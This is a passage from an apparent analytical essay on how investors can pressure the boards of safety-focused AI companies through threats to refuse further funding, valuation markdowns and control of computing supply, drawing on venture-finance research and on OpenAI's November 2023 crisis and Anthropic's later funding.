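Making a smaller threat would not help an investor that has no rival to back. With an outside option of $0.2 billion and a 5% stake, it gains from refusing only if the company would lose less than $4 billion, and the directors would accept that loss to keep their decision. With a rival to back, the limit rises to $30 billion. Even then, the investor would lose by carrying out a threat that reduced the company's value by $40 billion, because its own stake would lose $2 billion and it expects only $1.5 billion from the rival. If other backers could replace enough of the money to keep the company's loss below $5 billion, the board could stand firm even if it were certain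 that the investor would refuse.

A rival company also makes an investor's threat to write down its stake more believable. If employees have nowhere to go as a group, an investor that threatens to write its stake down to zero is probably exaggerating, but zero may be a realistic estimate once a rival has offered to hire them all. The investor may also care less about harming the original company if it expects to own part of the rival.

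Employers who threaten to move away have the same advantage. According to Multinational Monitor, 51% of American employers facing union elections in 1998 and 1999 threatened to close all or part of the workplace if the union won. The threats were weaker in industries that could not easily move.

An investor with a poor outside option can try to make its threat credible in other ways. Ellsberg's list includes making an irrevocable commitment, putting up something to forfeit, and appearing irrational. An investor might publicly promise to back the chief executive's next company, so that it would lose face by staying with the old one. If the board holds firm, though, the investor must either carry out a threat that hurts itself or reveal that it was bluffing. Slantchev (2014) adds in *National Security Strategy* that a threatener can change its future payoffs. A venture firm deals with many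 companies, so it might accept a loss at one to make the others believe its threats.

### Many investors acting separately

Most large startups have several investors, and their separate decisions can produce a different result. Suppose ten investors each own 5% of the same company and no rival exists. Each refusal now costs the company $1.6 billion, so ten refusals cost $16 billion, as before. An investor deciding alone counts only the loss its refusal causes to its own stake, which is 5% of $1.6 billion, or $80 million. It can earn $200 million more elsewhere, so it refuses.

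If all ten reason this way, each loses $800 million on its stake to gain $200 million. All ten would do better if they kept investing, but none can make that happen alone. The board could accept three refusals, which would cost $4.8 billion, but a fourth would raise the loss above $5 billion.

In this example, the ten investors' threat to refuse would be less credible if they coordinated. Together they own half the company, and by refusing they would lose $8 billion and gain only $2 billion. A board that knew these figures could treat their joint threat as a bluff but still have good reason to fear that they would leave one by one. Those separate departures would be coercion on Nozick's definition only if the investors were trying to change the board's decision. The directors might also find them harder to stop, because no one could promise on behalf of all ten that the money would return.

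A rival company can make the group's joint threat credible. If each of the ten investors could gain $1.5 billion by backing the rival, together they would gain $15 billion, well above the $8 billion they would lose. If the rival had room for only a few of them, each would have a reason to move before the others.

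## Valuation markdowns

A threatened markdown may be an honest warning, depending partly on whether the lower figure is right. The rules for valuing private stakes give investors considerable discretion over that figure.

### How investors value a private stake

Under ASC 820, the American accounting standard for measuring fair value, an asset's fair value is the price its holder would receive in an orderly sale on the day of the valuation, even if the holder has no wish to sell. FASB (2011), the board that writes the standard, calls this an exit price because it is what the stake would sell for now, regardless of what the holder paid. The holder must use the assumptions that buyers and sellers acting in their own economic interest would use. An investor can therefore mark down its stake because a research team has resigned, since a buyer would pay less for the company without that team,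 but not because it is angry with the board.

The standard also ranks the evidence. According to Deloitte's *10.5 Fair Value Hierarchy*, quoted prices for identical assets in active markets come first (Level 1), then other observable information (Level 2), and then unobservable information, such as an investor's own forecasts (Level 3). Valuations of startup stakes often depend on the lower levels, so AICPA (2019), the American accountants' professional body, considers venture funds' holdings much harder to value than the mostly listed shares that mutual funds own.

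IPEV's *International Private Equity and Venture Capital Valuation Guidelines* (2022), the edition in force in November 2023, offers venture funds more practical advice. The guidelines are voluntary, but dozens of industry associations endorse them, including the American one. Under them, a valuer starts from the price of the last investment and then considers what has changed. Suppose a fund bought a company at 10 times its yearly earnings when similar listed companies traded at 12 times. If those companies now trade at 15 times, the fund might keep the gap of two and value its company at 13 times earnings, or keep the ratio and use 12.5. IPEV accepts either method if the fund applies it consistently.

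Investors can't value a young AI company at a multiple of its earnings if it has none, so they look at whether it has met technical and commercial goals, how fast it is spending, and how likely it is to raise more money. IPEV lists changes in management or strategy among the events that can alter fair value. If only a few outcomes seem possible, the valuer can estimate what the investment would be worth in each, including one in which the investors get nothing, and average those values weighted by probability. The valuer may use only information that was "known or knowable" on the valuation date, and should be wary of excessive caution, because an undervaluation is as wrong as an overvaluation.

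IPEV revised its valuation guidelines in December 2025. Snook and Lewis (2026) explain in *IPEV Guideline Updates* that, under one of the changes, investors with little information must still estimate fair value but may allow for the higher return a buyer would want in exchange for the uncertainty. A board that tells investors nothing about its reasons can therefore give them legitimate grounds to lower their marks.

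### Who reports a mark, and who checks it

Venture funds usually report the estimated value of their holdings each quarter to the pension funds, endowments and wealthy people whose money they manage. These reports are private, so the public learns of a markdown only if somebody discloses it.

Mutual funds publish the values they assign to their holdings. Savers buy and sell fund shares at a price based on those values, so if a value is wrong, some of them pay too much or receive too little. Under the rule described in the SEC's *Good Faith Determinations of Fair Value*, the fund's board must determine fair value in good faith when no reliable market quotation exists. The board can delegate this work to the fund's adviser but must oversee it. The fund must test its valuation methods and must generally keep supporting records for six years. The rule applies to registered funds, and most venture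 funds are not registered.

A company that holds shares in another company does not always report them at fair value. Deloitte's *10.1 Introduction* notes that ASC 820, the standard for measuring fair value, applies only where another accounting rule requires or permits fair value. A corporate investor with significant influence normally uses the equity method instead, recording its share of the other company's profits and losses. Microsoft accounts for its OpenAI stake this way. Microsoft, the investor with the most power over OpenAI in 2023, therefore had no regular fair-value mark to lower, although it would have had to record a loss if the stake had permanently lost value.

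*Interim Fund Performance and Fundraising in Private Equity* (Barber and Yasuda, 2015) notes that outside auditors generally check the values venture funds report. Auditors can ask what method the fund used, where its inputs came from and why it changed either. They can reject a figure that nobody could justify. But when most of the inputs are unobservable, several figures may be reasonable, and the fund's managers choose among them.

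### Other figures that look like marks

News reports often use "valuation" for several figures that come from different people and serve different purposes.

| Figure | Who sets it | New money for the company? | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | One investor, by estimate | No | The investor's own accounts |
| Price in a down round | The company and the buyers of its new shares | Yes | Raising money |
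| Tender price | Buyers and the shareholders who sell to them | No | Letting employees and others cash out |
| Tax valuation | Usually an appraiser working for the company | No | Setting the price of employees' options |

An option lets an employee buy a share later at a fixed price. American tax law penalises employees if that price is below the common stock's value on the day the option is granted, so companies commission an appraisal of the stock, usually at least once a year. An investor's mark doesn't set the appraised value, because the investor normally owns preferred stock with extra rights and the appraiser values common stock under a different standard. A lower appraisal can help recruitment, since new employees get options with a lower fixed price.

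Valuation figures influence one another. A down round is strong evidence that existing marks are too high, and an appraiser may consider a recent tender. But an investor can cut its mark without any shares changing hands, and the cut doesn't change the company's bank balance.

### How much room for judgment there is

*Squaring venture capital valuations with reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2020) examined 135 American "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. Because a reported valuation applies the newest share price to every share, it overstates the company's value when the newest investors have protections that other shareholders lack. The paper found that 14% of the companies had guaranteed recent investors a minimum return in a stock market listing, 24% had let them veto a listing at a low price, and 32% had put them ahead of all other investors.

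They read these terms in legal filings and built a model to value each class of share separately. On average, the reported valuations were 48% above the model's fair value, and 14 companies were more than 100% above. The model valued almost half of the companies, 65 of the 135, at less than $1 billion. An earlier version of the model valued the payments company Square at $2.2 billion when its reported valuation was $6 billion, according to Stanford GSB (2017). Square listed in 2015 at $2.66 billion, much closer to the model's figure. A single listing is weak evidence for the model, and its results depend on assumptions about how each company might eventually be sold.

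The gap between a company's headline price and its modelled fair value gives an investor a defensible way to mark down its stake. If the headline price is 48% above fair value, switching to the model would lower the valuation by about a third. An auditor might well accept the model as more accurate. But switching in the week of a boardroom dispute would look odd, since the share terms would have been the same the week before.

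Mutual funds allow a more direct test, because several often own the same security and publish their valuations of it. In *Private Company Valuations by Mutual Funds*, Agarwal, Barber and colleagues collected the marks of 235 funds from 43 fund companies on 334 private securities between 2010 and 2018. They compared marks on the same series of shares on the same date, so different contract terms could not explain the differences. Across fund companies, the average spread was 9.6%, roughly the difference between marks of $19 and $22, and it exceeded 24.8% in a tenth of the comparisons. Marks hardly differed among funds run by the same company, probably because one committee sets them all.

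The funds were also slow to update their marks. They left a mark unchanged in 46% of quarters, and most large changes came when the company sold new shares. Punishment is not the obvious explanation for a 10% spread, but an investor could lower its mark by that much and still look normal. A sudden cut to zero would far exceed the usual disagreement between funds.

Errors in startup valuations tend to be upward. Agarwal, Barber and colleagues, in *Do investors overvalue startups?*, found that mutual funds reported values for their junior startup stakes 43% above the estimates of a model that accounted for other shareholders' stronger rights. Yasuda, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), presenting the same study, added that this overvaluation declined after down rounds and shortly before listings. Many reported valuations are therefore already somewhat too high, so an investor who wants to mark down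 a stake can do so honestly and choose when.

### Do fund managers shade their marks?

Fund managers have a motive to value their holdings highly, because they raise a new fund every few years and use the current fund's performance to attract investors. Barber and Yasuda studied more than 800 American buyout and venture funds raised between 1993 and 2009. Managers whose current venture fund ranked in the top quarter of its age group raised another at 4.5 times the rate of those in the bottom quarter. After fundraising ended, markdowns became larger and more frequent, but mainly among less established managers who had sold few of their companies and so had little else to show potential investors.

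Other research is more reassuring. Kaplan (2018), in *Do Private Equity Funds Manipulate Reported Returns?*, describes a study, with Gregory Brown and Oleg Gredil, of 2,071 buyout and venture funds. Some poor performers appeared to overstate their values, while the best funds understated theirs, according to NBER's summary of the study. Managers who reported aggressive valuations were less likely to raise another fund, which suggests that institutional investors usually saw through them. *Do Private Equity Managers Raise Funds on (Sur)real Returns?* (2019), an article on CLS Blue Sky Blog, gives an innocent reason why performance peaks around fundraising. Strong early deals rise in value beforehand, and weaker later ones lose value afterwards. The article reports no inflated valuations for individual deals.

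None of these researchers looked for marks that an investor had lowered to punish a company, so their evidence on the question is indirect. A dramatic markdown would seriously hurt a weak manager who was raising money, but a famous firm with a long record of successes could withstand one, and the best funds already tend to report low valuations. OpenAI's venture backers included several such famous firms.

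### Fidelity's markdowns of X

The fund company Fidelity helped finance Elon Musk's $44 billion purchase of Twitter, now X, in October 2022. Its Blue Chip Growth Fund first reported its holding at $19.66 million. A month later it reported $8.63 million, down 56%, and by the end of August 2024 about $4.2 million, down 79% from the first figure. Fidelity did not announce these changes, but reporters found them in the fund's routine disclosures, and each new figure brought more headlines about the collapse of X.

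Fidelity's 79% markdown applied to its shares in X, and about $13 billion of the purchase price was debt. If the remaining $31 billion of equity had lost 79% of its value, it would have been worth some $6.6 billion. With the debt at face value, the whole business would have been worth nearly $20 billion. Many reports instead applied the 79% to the whole purchase price and concluded that X was worth less than $10 billion.

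In March 2025 Musk's AI company, xAI, bought X in a deal that valued X's equity at $33 billion. Since Musk controlled both companies, that price is weak evidence that Fidelity had valued X too low. There is no sign that Fidelity wanted anything from X in return for a higher valuation, and it could not have removed Musk by changing its valuation. But the episode shows how much attention one minority investor's estimate can attract, even when the investor publishes it without comment.

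### How a lower mark could hurt a company

A markdown can harm a company only if people other than the investor learn of it and change what they do.

A markdown affects a company most directly through new investors. A low mark from an existing backer, like a refusal to invest again, may persuade them to offer a lower price. In a March statement on market conditions, IPEV (2026) described fair value as something investors and boards use to interpret risk and allocate capital. Suppose a company wants to raise $5 billion. If new investors value it at $86 billion before their money arrives, they receive about 5.5% of it. If they value it at $43 billion, they receive about 10.4%, and everyone else's share shrinks further. Some earlier investors may also hold anti-dilution rights, which give them extra shares after a down round at the expense of founders and employees.

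Employees may react to a markdown before the company sells any new shares. Equity worth $1 million when the company is valued at $86 billion is worth about $337,000 at $29 billion. The markdown doesn't change how many shares an employee holds or the terms of any options, but it may lower what the employee expects from the next tender offer. People with offers from rivals then have less reason to stay, and recruits may ask for cash instead of equity.

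Lenders care mainly about cash, revenue and missed payments, and a change in an investor's valuation seldom triggers any term in a loan agreement. But a lender to an unprofitable startup often counts on the startup's investors to keep funding it. If a large backer writes its stake down to zero, the lender may refuse to renew a loan or ask for tighter terms. Some startup loans also let the lender demand early repayment if the investors abandon the company.

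Customers have a similar worry. A bank that builds its services on one AI company's model wants that company to exist in five years. It might delay a contract or sign up a second supplier after reading that investors think the company is worthless.

These reactions can feed on each other. If staff and customers leave, the company is worth less, and a mark that was too low when the investor announced it becomes accurate. It is hard to say how often this happens. Agarwal and colleagues measured how marks affect the mutual funds that report them, not how they affect the startups. A markdown should do the most damage when outsiders believe the investor knows something they don't. OpenAI's troubles in November 2023 were public news, so outsiders would have learned little about the company's condition from a write-down, though it might still have shown them that its backers were giving up.

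### What an OpenAI stake was worth on 20 November 2023

Take a fund that paid $10 million for an interest in OpenAI at the $29 billion valuation of April 2023. Ignoring later dilution and any differences between classes of interest, the fund's stake is worth:

stake = $10 million × (value of OpenAI ÷ $29 billion)

The OpenAI stake is worth $29.7 million at the planned tender offer's $86 billion valuation, $10 million if held at cost, and zero if OpenAI is worthless.

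Before the dismissal, $86 billion was good but imperfect evidence of value. Kaur reported for Reuters that the tender offer had not closed, and IPEV's guidelines require a valuer to adjust an agreed price for the chance that the deal falls through. By Monday 20 November, nearly all the staff were threatening to leave, so the fund could no longer use the old price unchanged.

It could, however, weigh the possible outcomes. Assume that OpenAI would be worth $86 billion if the staff stayed and $5 billion if they left, for its existing technology, customers and cash. Both numbers are assumptions, and the second is little more than a guess. If *q* is the probability that the staff leave:

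expected value of OpenAI = q × $5 billion + (1 − q) × $86 billion

| Chance that the staff leave | Expected value of OpenAI | Value of the fund's stake |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $65.8 billion | $22.7 million |
| 50% | $45.5 billion | $15.7 million |
| 75% | $25.3 billion | $8.7 million |
| 90% | $13.1 billion | $4.5 million |
| 100% | $5 billion | $1.7 million |

A mark at cost corresponds to a 70% chance that the staff would leave. The mark could also be right if that chance was lower, because a buyer would have wanted a discount for the uncertainty. With a 50% chance of departure and a 30% discount, the stake comes to about $11 million.

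As of that Monday, a mass departure was quite possible, but investors were still trying to bring Altman back, which would probably have kept the staff. A valuer could reasonably have put the chance of departure anywhere from a third to three quarters. Marking the stake at cost was therefore defensible, provided the fund had reassessed the value and not just left the old number in place. An $86 billion valuation was too high to defend because it assumed almost no chance that the staff would leave.

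Zero is the hardest figure to defend. Even if OpenAI would have been worth nothing without its staff, the fund's stake would still have been worth $3 million at a 90% chance of their leaving. To justify zero, the fund would have needed to be almost certain that the staff would leave, which nobody could have known that day, and that nothing would then remain for its class of investor. That second condition is more plausible than it sounds, because OpenAI's investors had accepted unusually weak rights and other claims might have come first.

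A low mark on Monday could still have been right even though Altman returned on Tuesday night, because IPEV allows a valuer to use later events only as evidence of conditions that already existed on the valuation date. After his return, according to the column reproduced by OODA Loop, investors could argue for less than $86 billion, because the crisis had exposed how fragile OpenAI's governance was, or for more, because Altman had won.

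### What limits a punitive markdown

The first obstacle to using a markdown as pressure is that accounting rules require an investor to value its stake as a buyer would, so a wish to punish the board doesn't justify a lower valuation. However, if the investor has decided not to fund the company again, and the company will struggle to find the money elsewhere, a buyer who knew this would pay less. The investor can then honestly lower its valuation to reflect harm that it intends to cause.

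Auditors make the rules harder to ignore, and so does backtesting, in which a fund compares its earlier marks with the price in a later sale and explains the difference. At the $80 billion valuation in Thrive's completed tender offer, the $10 million stake was worth $27.6 million, so a fund that had reported it at zero three months before would have had to explain the large difference.

A markdown also hurts the investor's own results. Suppose the fund in the example had invested a total of $100 million, and its other holdings were worth $120 million. It could report $1.50 of value for every dollar invested with OpenAI valued at $86 billion, but only $1.20 with OpenAI at zero. That might drop it out of the top quarter of funds of the same age just as it was raising its next fund. The loss is temporary if the company recovers and the fund marks its stake back up, so a firm that isn't raising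 money would have less to fear.

Mutual funds run an extra risk because their investors can take their money out. Agarwal and colleagues describe the Firsthand Technology Value Fund, which had nearly 10% of its assets in a solar company, SoloPower, and valued that stake at more than four times what it had paid. When SoloPower sold new shares in December 2010 at the same price as in the previous round, the fund cut its valuation of the stake by more than 70%. The fund's own shares fell sharply in value, and in 2011 it became a closed-end fund, whose investors cannot redeem their shares on demand. Agarwal and colleagues also found that investors pulled money out faster after poor results when a fund held many private securities and the venture market was doing badly. A manager who undervalues a holding out of spite risks setting off such withdrawals and underpays investors who sell while the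 valuation is too low.

These limits apply only to marks that investors report. On 20 November 2023, most venture funds did not have to report anything until the quarter ended on 31 December. An investor could tell a journalist that it was considering a write-down to zero without a valuation model or an auditor's approval, and without changing its reported returns. If the board gave way before the quarter ended, the investor would never have to record the loss.

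## Withheld follow-on funding

An investor's refusal to invest again leaves a company with less cash, whereas a markdown changes what people believe about the company. The investor also doesn't have to justify refusing, since it has no obligation to buy shares it never promised to buy. With a markdown, accounting rules limit the value it may report.

### Why venture money comes in stages

Venture funds usually pay for one milestone at a time, such as a working prototype, and then decide whether to continue. Gilson (2002) explains in *Engineering a Venture Capital Market* that first-round investors expect to join later rounds but have no contractual duty to, even if the company meets every milestone. The two sides negotiate a new price and terms for each round.

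Suppose a product needs $10 million for a prototype and another $40 million to reach the market. The prototype has a 25% chance of working, and if it works, the product has an 80% chance of becoming a business worth $200 million. An investor who pays the whole $50 million at the start can expect to get back $40 million, a loss of $10 million. If the investor can instead pay for the prototype first and stop if it fails, the expected return is still $40 million but average spending falls to $20 million, for an expected gain of $20 million.

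A founder who already had the full $50 million might continue with a failed prototype, because the money belongs to someone else. Staging lets the investor decide whether to continue. Gilson adds that founders work harder when they must earn the next round, and that their accepting this test suggests they believe their own projections. Weiss quotes Sahlman (1990), who called staging "the key to the relationship between the entrepreneur and the venture capitalist" in *The Structure and Governance of Venture-Capital Organizations*.

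If investors release money in stages to monitor companies, they should check most often on those that outsiders find hard to judge. Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, found this pattern in a random sample of 794 venture-backed firms. Investors monitored firms more frequently in industries with few tangible assets, heavy research spending and high market values relative to the book value of their assets. An AI company that rents its computers fits that description. The findings support the idea that staging helps investors monitor companies, but Gompers did not test whether investors use it to change a company's strategy.

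### Who takes control when cash runs short

In 1992 the economists Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton proposed a theory of when investors should control a company. In their model, the entrepreneur has no wealth and cares about more than money, while the investor cares only about money. A contract can't cover every future decision, so it has to specify who will make the rest. Often the best arrangement is for the entrepreneur to keep control while the company does well and for the investor to take over when it does badly.

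Kaplan and Stromberg (2003) found contracts of this kind among 213 investments by 14 venture firms in 119 companies, mostly in the late 1990s. Investors held a majority of board seats in 25% of cases and founders in 14%, while neither side had a majority in the rest. But 18% of the contracts gave investors control of the board if the company performed badly. In one, they gained voting control if earnings fell below an agreed figure. If the company instead listed on the stock market on good enough terms, the investors' preferred shares would convert to common stock in 95% of the rounds and lose most of their special rights.

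A safety mission is a non-monetary goal like those in Aghion and Bolton's model, but a mission-driven board is supposed to keep control even when the company does badly. OpenAI's nonprofit would have controlled the business however badly it performed, so investors who wanted more say when cash ran short had to bargain for it.

### The danger of hold-up

An investor who can stop funding a company can also exploit the company's dependence on that money. Economists call this hold-up. Once a founder has put years into a company and has no other backer, the investor can offer an unfairly low price for the next round even if the company has met its targets. Gilson argues that funding a company in stages moves the power to behave badly from the founder to the investor.

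Fluck, Garrison and Myers (2005), in *Venture Capital Contracting and Syndication*, used a computer model of a company that raises money twice. In the model, a founder who expects to lose out in the second round works less hard from the start, which also reduces the value of the investor's shares. In many versions of the model, this loss outweighed the benefits of investing in stages, and both sides did better if the investor provided all the money at the start. They did better still when new investors joined the second round on competitive terms, because the original investor then owned a smaller share of a more valuable company. Replacing shares with debt did not help, because the investor could demand a high interest rate instead. These results depend on assumptions about how burdensome the founder's effort is and how much value it adds, although Fluck and colleagues tried a wide range.

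Gilson thinks reputation limits hold-up in practice. Venture firms need to attract founders to future deals, many firms have offices close together, and stories of bad behaviour spread quickly. This protects founders better than it protects mission-driven boards. When OpenAI's investors sided with a founder against the board in November 2023, other founders may well have approved.

### How investors use their position

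A tranche is the most explicit form of staging because the contract states what the company must do to get the money. In about 15% of the financings that Kaplan and Stromberg studied, investors paid only part of their commitment at the start. In two of those financings, they paid 5%. The later payments most often depended on specified actions by the company, and less often on its financial results or other measures of performance. A tranche gives the company some protection, because an investor cannot change its mind if the company meets the condition. But if the condition is a product launch, a board that delays the launch for safety reasons may lose the money even if no investor threatens to withhold it.

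Existing investors can also make it hard to raise money elsewhere. *Do VCs Use Inside Rounds to Dilute Founders?* (Broughman and Fried, 2012) explains that venture funds typically negotiate blocking rights over later rounds. They could use these rights to veto every offer but their own. Even a right of first refusal, which lets them take a deal the company has negotiated with someone else, deters outsiders. An outsider must spend time and money studying the company, but will lose the deal if the price is attractive and get to invest only if the existing investors, who know the company best, don't want to.

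This is why it is such a bad signal when an existing investor refuses to put in more money. According to Fluck and colleagues, the refusal usually amounts to a decision to close the company. A dispute over safety might be an exception if outside investors could see that the existing investor had left because of a policy and still thought well of the technology. They might then fund the company themselves, unless they disliked the policy for the same reason.

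Pay-to-play terms put pressure on the investors. An investor who doesn't buy its share of a new round loses some of its rights, often because its preferred shares convert to common stock. Suppose preferred shares entitle one investor to $20 million from a sale and the others to $80 million, all before common stockholders receive anything. If the company sells for $100 million, the investor receives its full $20 million. If it skipped a pay-to-play round and now holds a quarter of the common stock instead, the others take their $80 million first and it receives a quarter of the remaining $20 million, or $5 million.

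Venture funds penalise their own backers in a similar way. They collect promised money in instalments, and *Governance Through Exit* (2004) describes terms under which a backer who fails to pay automatically forfeits part of its interest in the fund. When a board faces a threat to withhold money, a pay-to-play term makes the threat less credible because the investor would be penalised for carrying it out. The term works better against one reluctant investor than against all of them, since there may be no round to join if everyone refuses. The investors leading a rescue may also demand the term themselves, which hurts smaller shareholders who cannot afford to take part.

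If no outsider will invest, the existing investors may fund the company alone in an inside round. They can then set a low price and increase their stake at the founders' expense. In one case, *Kalashian v. Advent*, venture investors who controlled the board bought shares at half a cent each and cut the founders' stake from 8% to 0.007%. The shares later reached $70 on the stock market, and the investors settled the founders' lawsuit for $15 million.

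Broughman and Fried found little evidence that this is common. They examined 90 follow-on rounds at 45 Silicon Valley companies that other firms bought in 2003 or 2004. Of these, 26 (29%) were inside rounds. More than half of the inside rounds were down rounds, compared with a quarter of the outside ones, but the companies raising inside down rounds were already in trouble. Nearly all the founders said their investors had encouraged them to look for outside money first. Relative to the eventual sale price, inside rounds valued companies more highly than outside rounds did, perhaps because investors feared lawsuits. Three of the 21 founders who went through an inside round thought its terms were unfair.

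The sample is small and includes only companies that found a buyer. The data also show only whether investors demanded cheap shares, not whether they demanded a change of strategy. An investor who paid a fair price but insisted on an earlier product launch would appear to have applied no pressure.

### How a shorter runway weakens a board

The directors in the earlier example ran a company worth $80 billion and would accept a loss of up to $5 billion to stand by their decision. Suppose the company spends $1 billion a month more than it earns. If its cash runs out before it finds a new backer, it will close and be worth nothing. It would normally have a 25% chance of finding one each month, but an existing investor's refusal to invest again cuts that to 12.5%.

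Let *n* be the runway in months and *h* the monthly chance of finding a backer:

n = cash ÷ monthly net spending

chance of closing = (1 − h)ⁿ

expected loss if the investor refuses (L) = $80 billion × (1 − h)ⁿ

As before, the board yields if p × L is more than $5 billion, where *p* is the chance that the investor carries out its threat.

| Cash (invented figures) | Runway | Chance of closing after a refusal | Expected loss (L) | Board yields if p is above |
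|---|---|---|---|---|
| $24 billion | 24 months | 4% | $3.2 billion | Never yields |
| $12 billion | 12 months | 20% | $16.1 billion | 31% |
| $6 billion | 6 months | 45% | $35.9 billion | 14% |
| $3 billion | 3 months | 67% | $53.6 billion | 9% |

A board with two years of cash can keep its decision even if it is certain that the investor will refuse follow-on funding, while a board with three months of cash gives way if it sees a one-in-ten chance of refusal.

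Much of the damage comes from the bad signal the refusal sends to other investors. If they ignored it, the monthly chance of finding a backer would stay at 25%. A company with 12 months of cash would then expect to lose only $2.5 billion, and the board could stand firm. The board could also halve the company's net spending, which would double the runway and move the company up one row, but an AI company might have to give up its next model to do so.

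The less cash a company has left, the more dangerous an investor's threat to withhold funding becomes, but the less believable it is. An investor that owns 5% of the company might gain $1.5 billion by backing a rival. If the company has 12 months of cash, refusing to fund it makes sense because the investor's share of the expected loss is only $0.8 billion. At six months, that share is $1.8 billion, so the investor would lose by refusing. The directors may therefore suspect a bluff, but they still cannot accept a 14% chance of being wrong.

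### What this means for safety

Weiss uses a simpler example to show that an investor could push even a perfectly public-spirited board into releasing a less safe product. In it, a startup is developing its first product, and a safety feature would add 10 units to the product's value to society but make it slightly less profitable. The startup's only investor threatens to close the company by withholding money unless it releases the product immediately.

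| Value to society without the feature | Value with the feature | Board's choice without pressure | Board's choice under pressure | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | No release | No release | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Add the feature, then release | No release; company closes | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Add the feature, then release | Release without the feature | 10 |

In the last row, the directors give way because they care about the public. They would rather release a useful product without the safety feature than release nothing. Weiss concludes that directors who give in to investors are not necessarily corrupt or insincere. Only directors determined to minimise risk above all else would resist the pressure, and they would deprive society of useful products.

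The argument is sound as far as it goes, but the example assumes that the investor's threat is credible. If the safer product would still make a good profit, an investor who closed the company would sacrifice a valuable stake to avoid a small loss. The threat is more credible if the feature would take so long to build that the investor would have to put in more money than it expected to recover. The example also depends on the startup having only one possible source of funds.

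### Easy money in 2025 and 2026

*When Everyone Wants In*, the law firm Goodwin's account of the market in 2026, describes investors competing so hard for stakes in a few leading AI companies that founders could dictate terms. Some founders obtained vetoes over future financings, while investors accepted limits on their own vetoes. Some startups agreed to two funding rounds at once, with a higher price for the second set in the contract, which reduces investors' chance to renegotiate between rounds. Goodwin stresses that this happened in a small part of the market and that ordinary startups still accepted standard terms.

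Anthropic could easily have replaced a venture fund that demanded weaker safety standards in return for further funding, because it had little trouble finding new backers. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, the investment firm ICONIQ led a $13 billion round in September 2025 that valued the company at $183 billion. Five months later GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, and the investment firm Coatue led a $30 billion round at $380 billion. By June 2026 the valuation was $965 billion, Fortune (2026) reported, and the backers included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and many venture firms.

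This seriously limits Weiss's argument, though Weiss partly anticipated it. In a summary for ECGI, a corporate governance institute, Weiss distinguished "celebrity startups" such as OpenAI and Anthropic from companies without their talent and fame. Those companies have fewer backers to choose from and still resemble the example much more closely.

Readily available funding does not necessarily help a mission-driven board either. The terms Goodwin describes strengthen founders, who may side with the investors, as Altman did in 2023. A company that many investors want to fund may still want more money than it can get without conditions. In 2024 and 2025, for example, OpenAI accepted money on condition that it restructure.

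### Computing power as a form of funding

Some of the largest investors in AI companies also supply their computers. According to a count Weiss cites, deals involving corporate investors provided 89.7% of the capital that generative AI startups raised worldwide in 2023. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, calculated that OpenAI paid Microsoft about 81% of its cost of revenue (the direct cost of providing its services) and close to half of its $34 billion in total costs.

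Such an investor can also refuse to supply more computing power, which may be harder for a company to cope with than a refusal of cash. Cloud credits, unlike cash, can be used only with the supplier that issued them. Moving to another supplier can mean adapting software to different chips, and a company that needs tens of thousands of chips may find that no other supplier has enough available. If a supplier cuts off computing that a company already uses, the company's products may stop working at once, whereas a company that fails to raise cash can keep operating until its existing money runs out.

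Contracts provide some protection, since a supplier that broke one to punish a board could face a lawsuit. But they don't oblige the supplier to provide the extra capacity that the next model will need, and some are easy to end. InterCapital describes an Anthropic computing contract worth up to $45 billion that either side can end at 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could lose that computing in three months, however much cash it holds.

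A supplier that cut off an AI company would also hurt itself. Cape Fear Advisors quotes Amazon as attributing most of a $12.3 billion gain in one quarter to its "nonvoting preferred stock in Anthropic". Amazon has a valuable stake and a large customer to lose, so a sudden cut-off is unlikely. A supplier is more likely to expand capacity slowly or less generously, and a board might find it hard to tell whether the supplier was applying pressure or was short of chips.

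### Do spending commitments bring the dependence back?

Anthropic's recent deals link investment and computing. AllMind lists a November 2025 agreement in which Microsoft committed up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. In April 2026 Amazon invested $5 billion and promised up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met certain milestones. Four fifths of the possible total was therefore conditional, even though Anthropic could choose among investors that year. If the milestones are commercial, Anthropic could lose some of that money by delaying a model for safety reasons.

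The commitments have since grown much larger. In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026. Anthropic's annualized revenue in April was just over $30 billion, more than triple its level at the end of 2025, and was probably much higher by November.

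These obligations stay fixed even if revenue falls. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. The board in the runway example could protect itself by cutting spending, but a company with long computing contracts has much less freedom to do that. If its directors hold back a model and sales suffer, the company must still pay for the computing, and its runway shortens just when investors have a reason to be unhappy.

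No single investor can close Anthropic by refusing to fund it, as one could with Weiss's startup. Anthropic buys computing from several suppliers, and its stock market listing gives it another way to raise money. But PitchBook (2026) notes that Amazon and Google are both its largest shareholders and its largest commercial partners, so a retreat by either would damage both its funding and its revenue. Competition among investors has made Anthropic less dependent on any one venture fund, but its computing contracts have made it more dependent on investors as a group and on a few suppliers.

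Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centres. That could reduce the influence of investors who rent computers to it, but Anthropic would need even more outside funding to build the centres.

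## Money on condition that the structure changes

Investors can offer money on condition that the board gives up some of its power. Ordinary staged financing also has conditions, such as delivering a working prototype, but a board that meets them still decides what to do next. Directors who give up control in return for one investment have less power to resist investors' demands before the next. If investors refuse to put in more money, the board stays in charge and another backer can replace the cash, but control given to shareholders can be regained only if they agree to return it.

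An investor can make a later tranche conditional on a change in the company's structure. It can also pay at once and keep the right to reclaim the money if the structure hasn't changed by a deadline. The second arrangement puts more pressure on the board because the company will probably have spent the money by then. Neither arrangement is coercion under Wertheimer's test, since the company agrees to the terms when it signs. OpenAI accepted both kinds of condition within six months.

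### The terms OpenAI accepted

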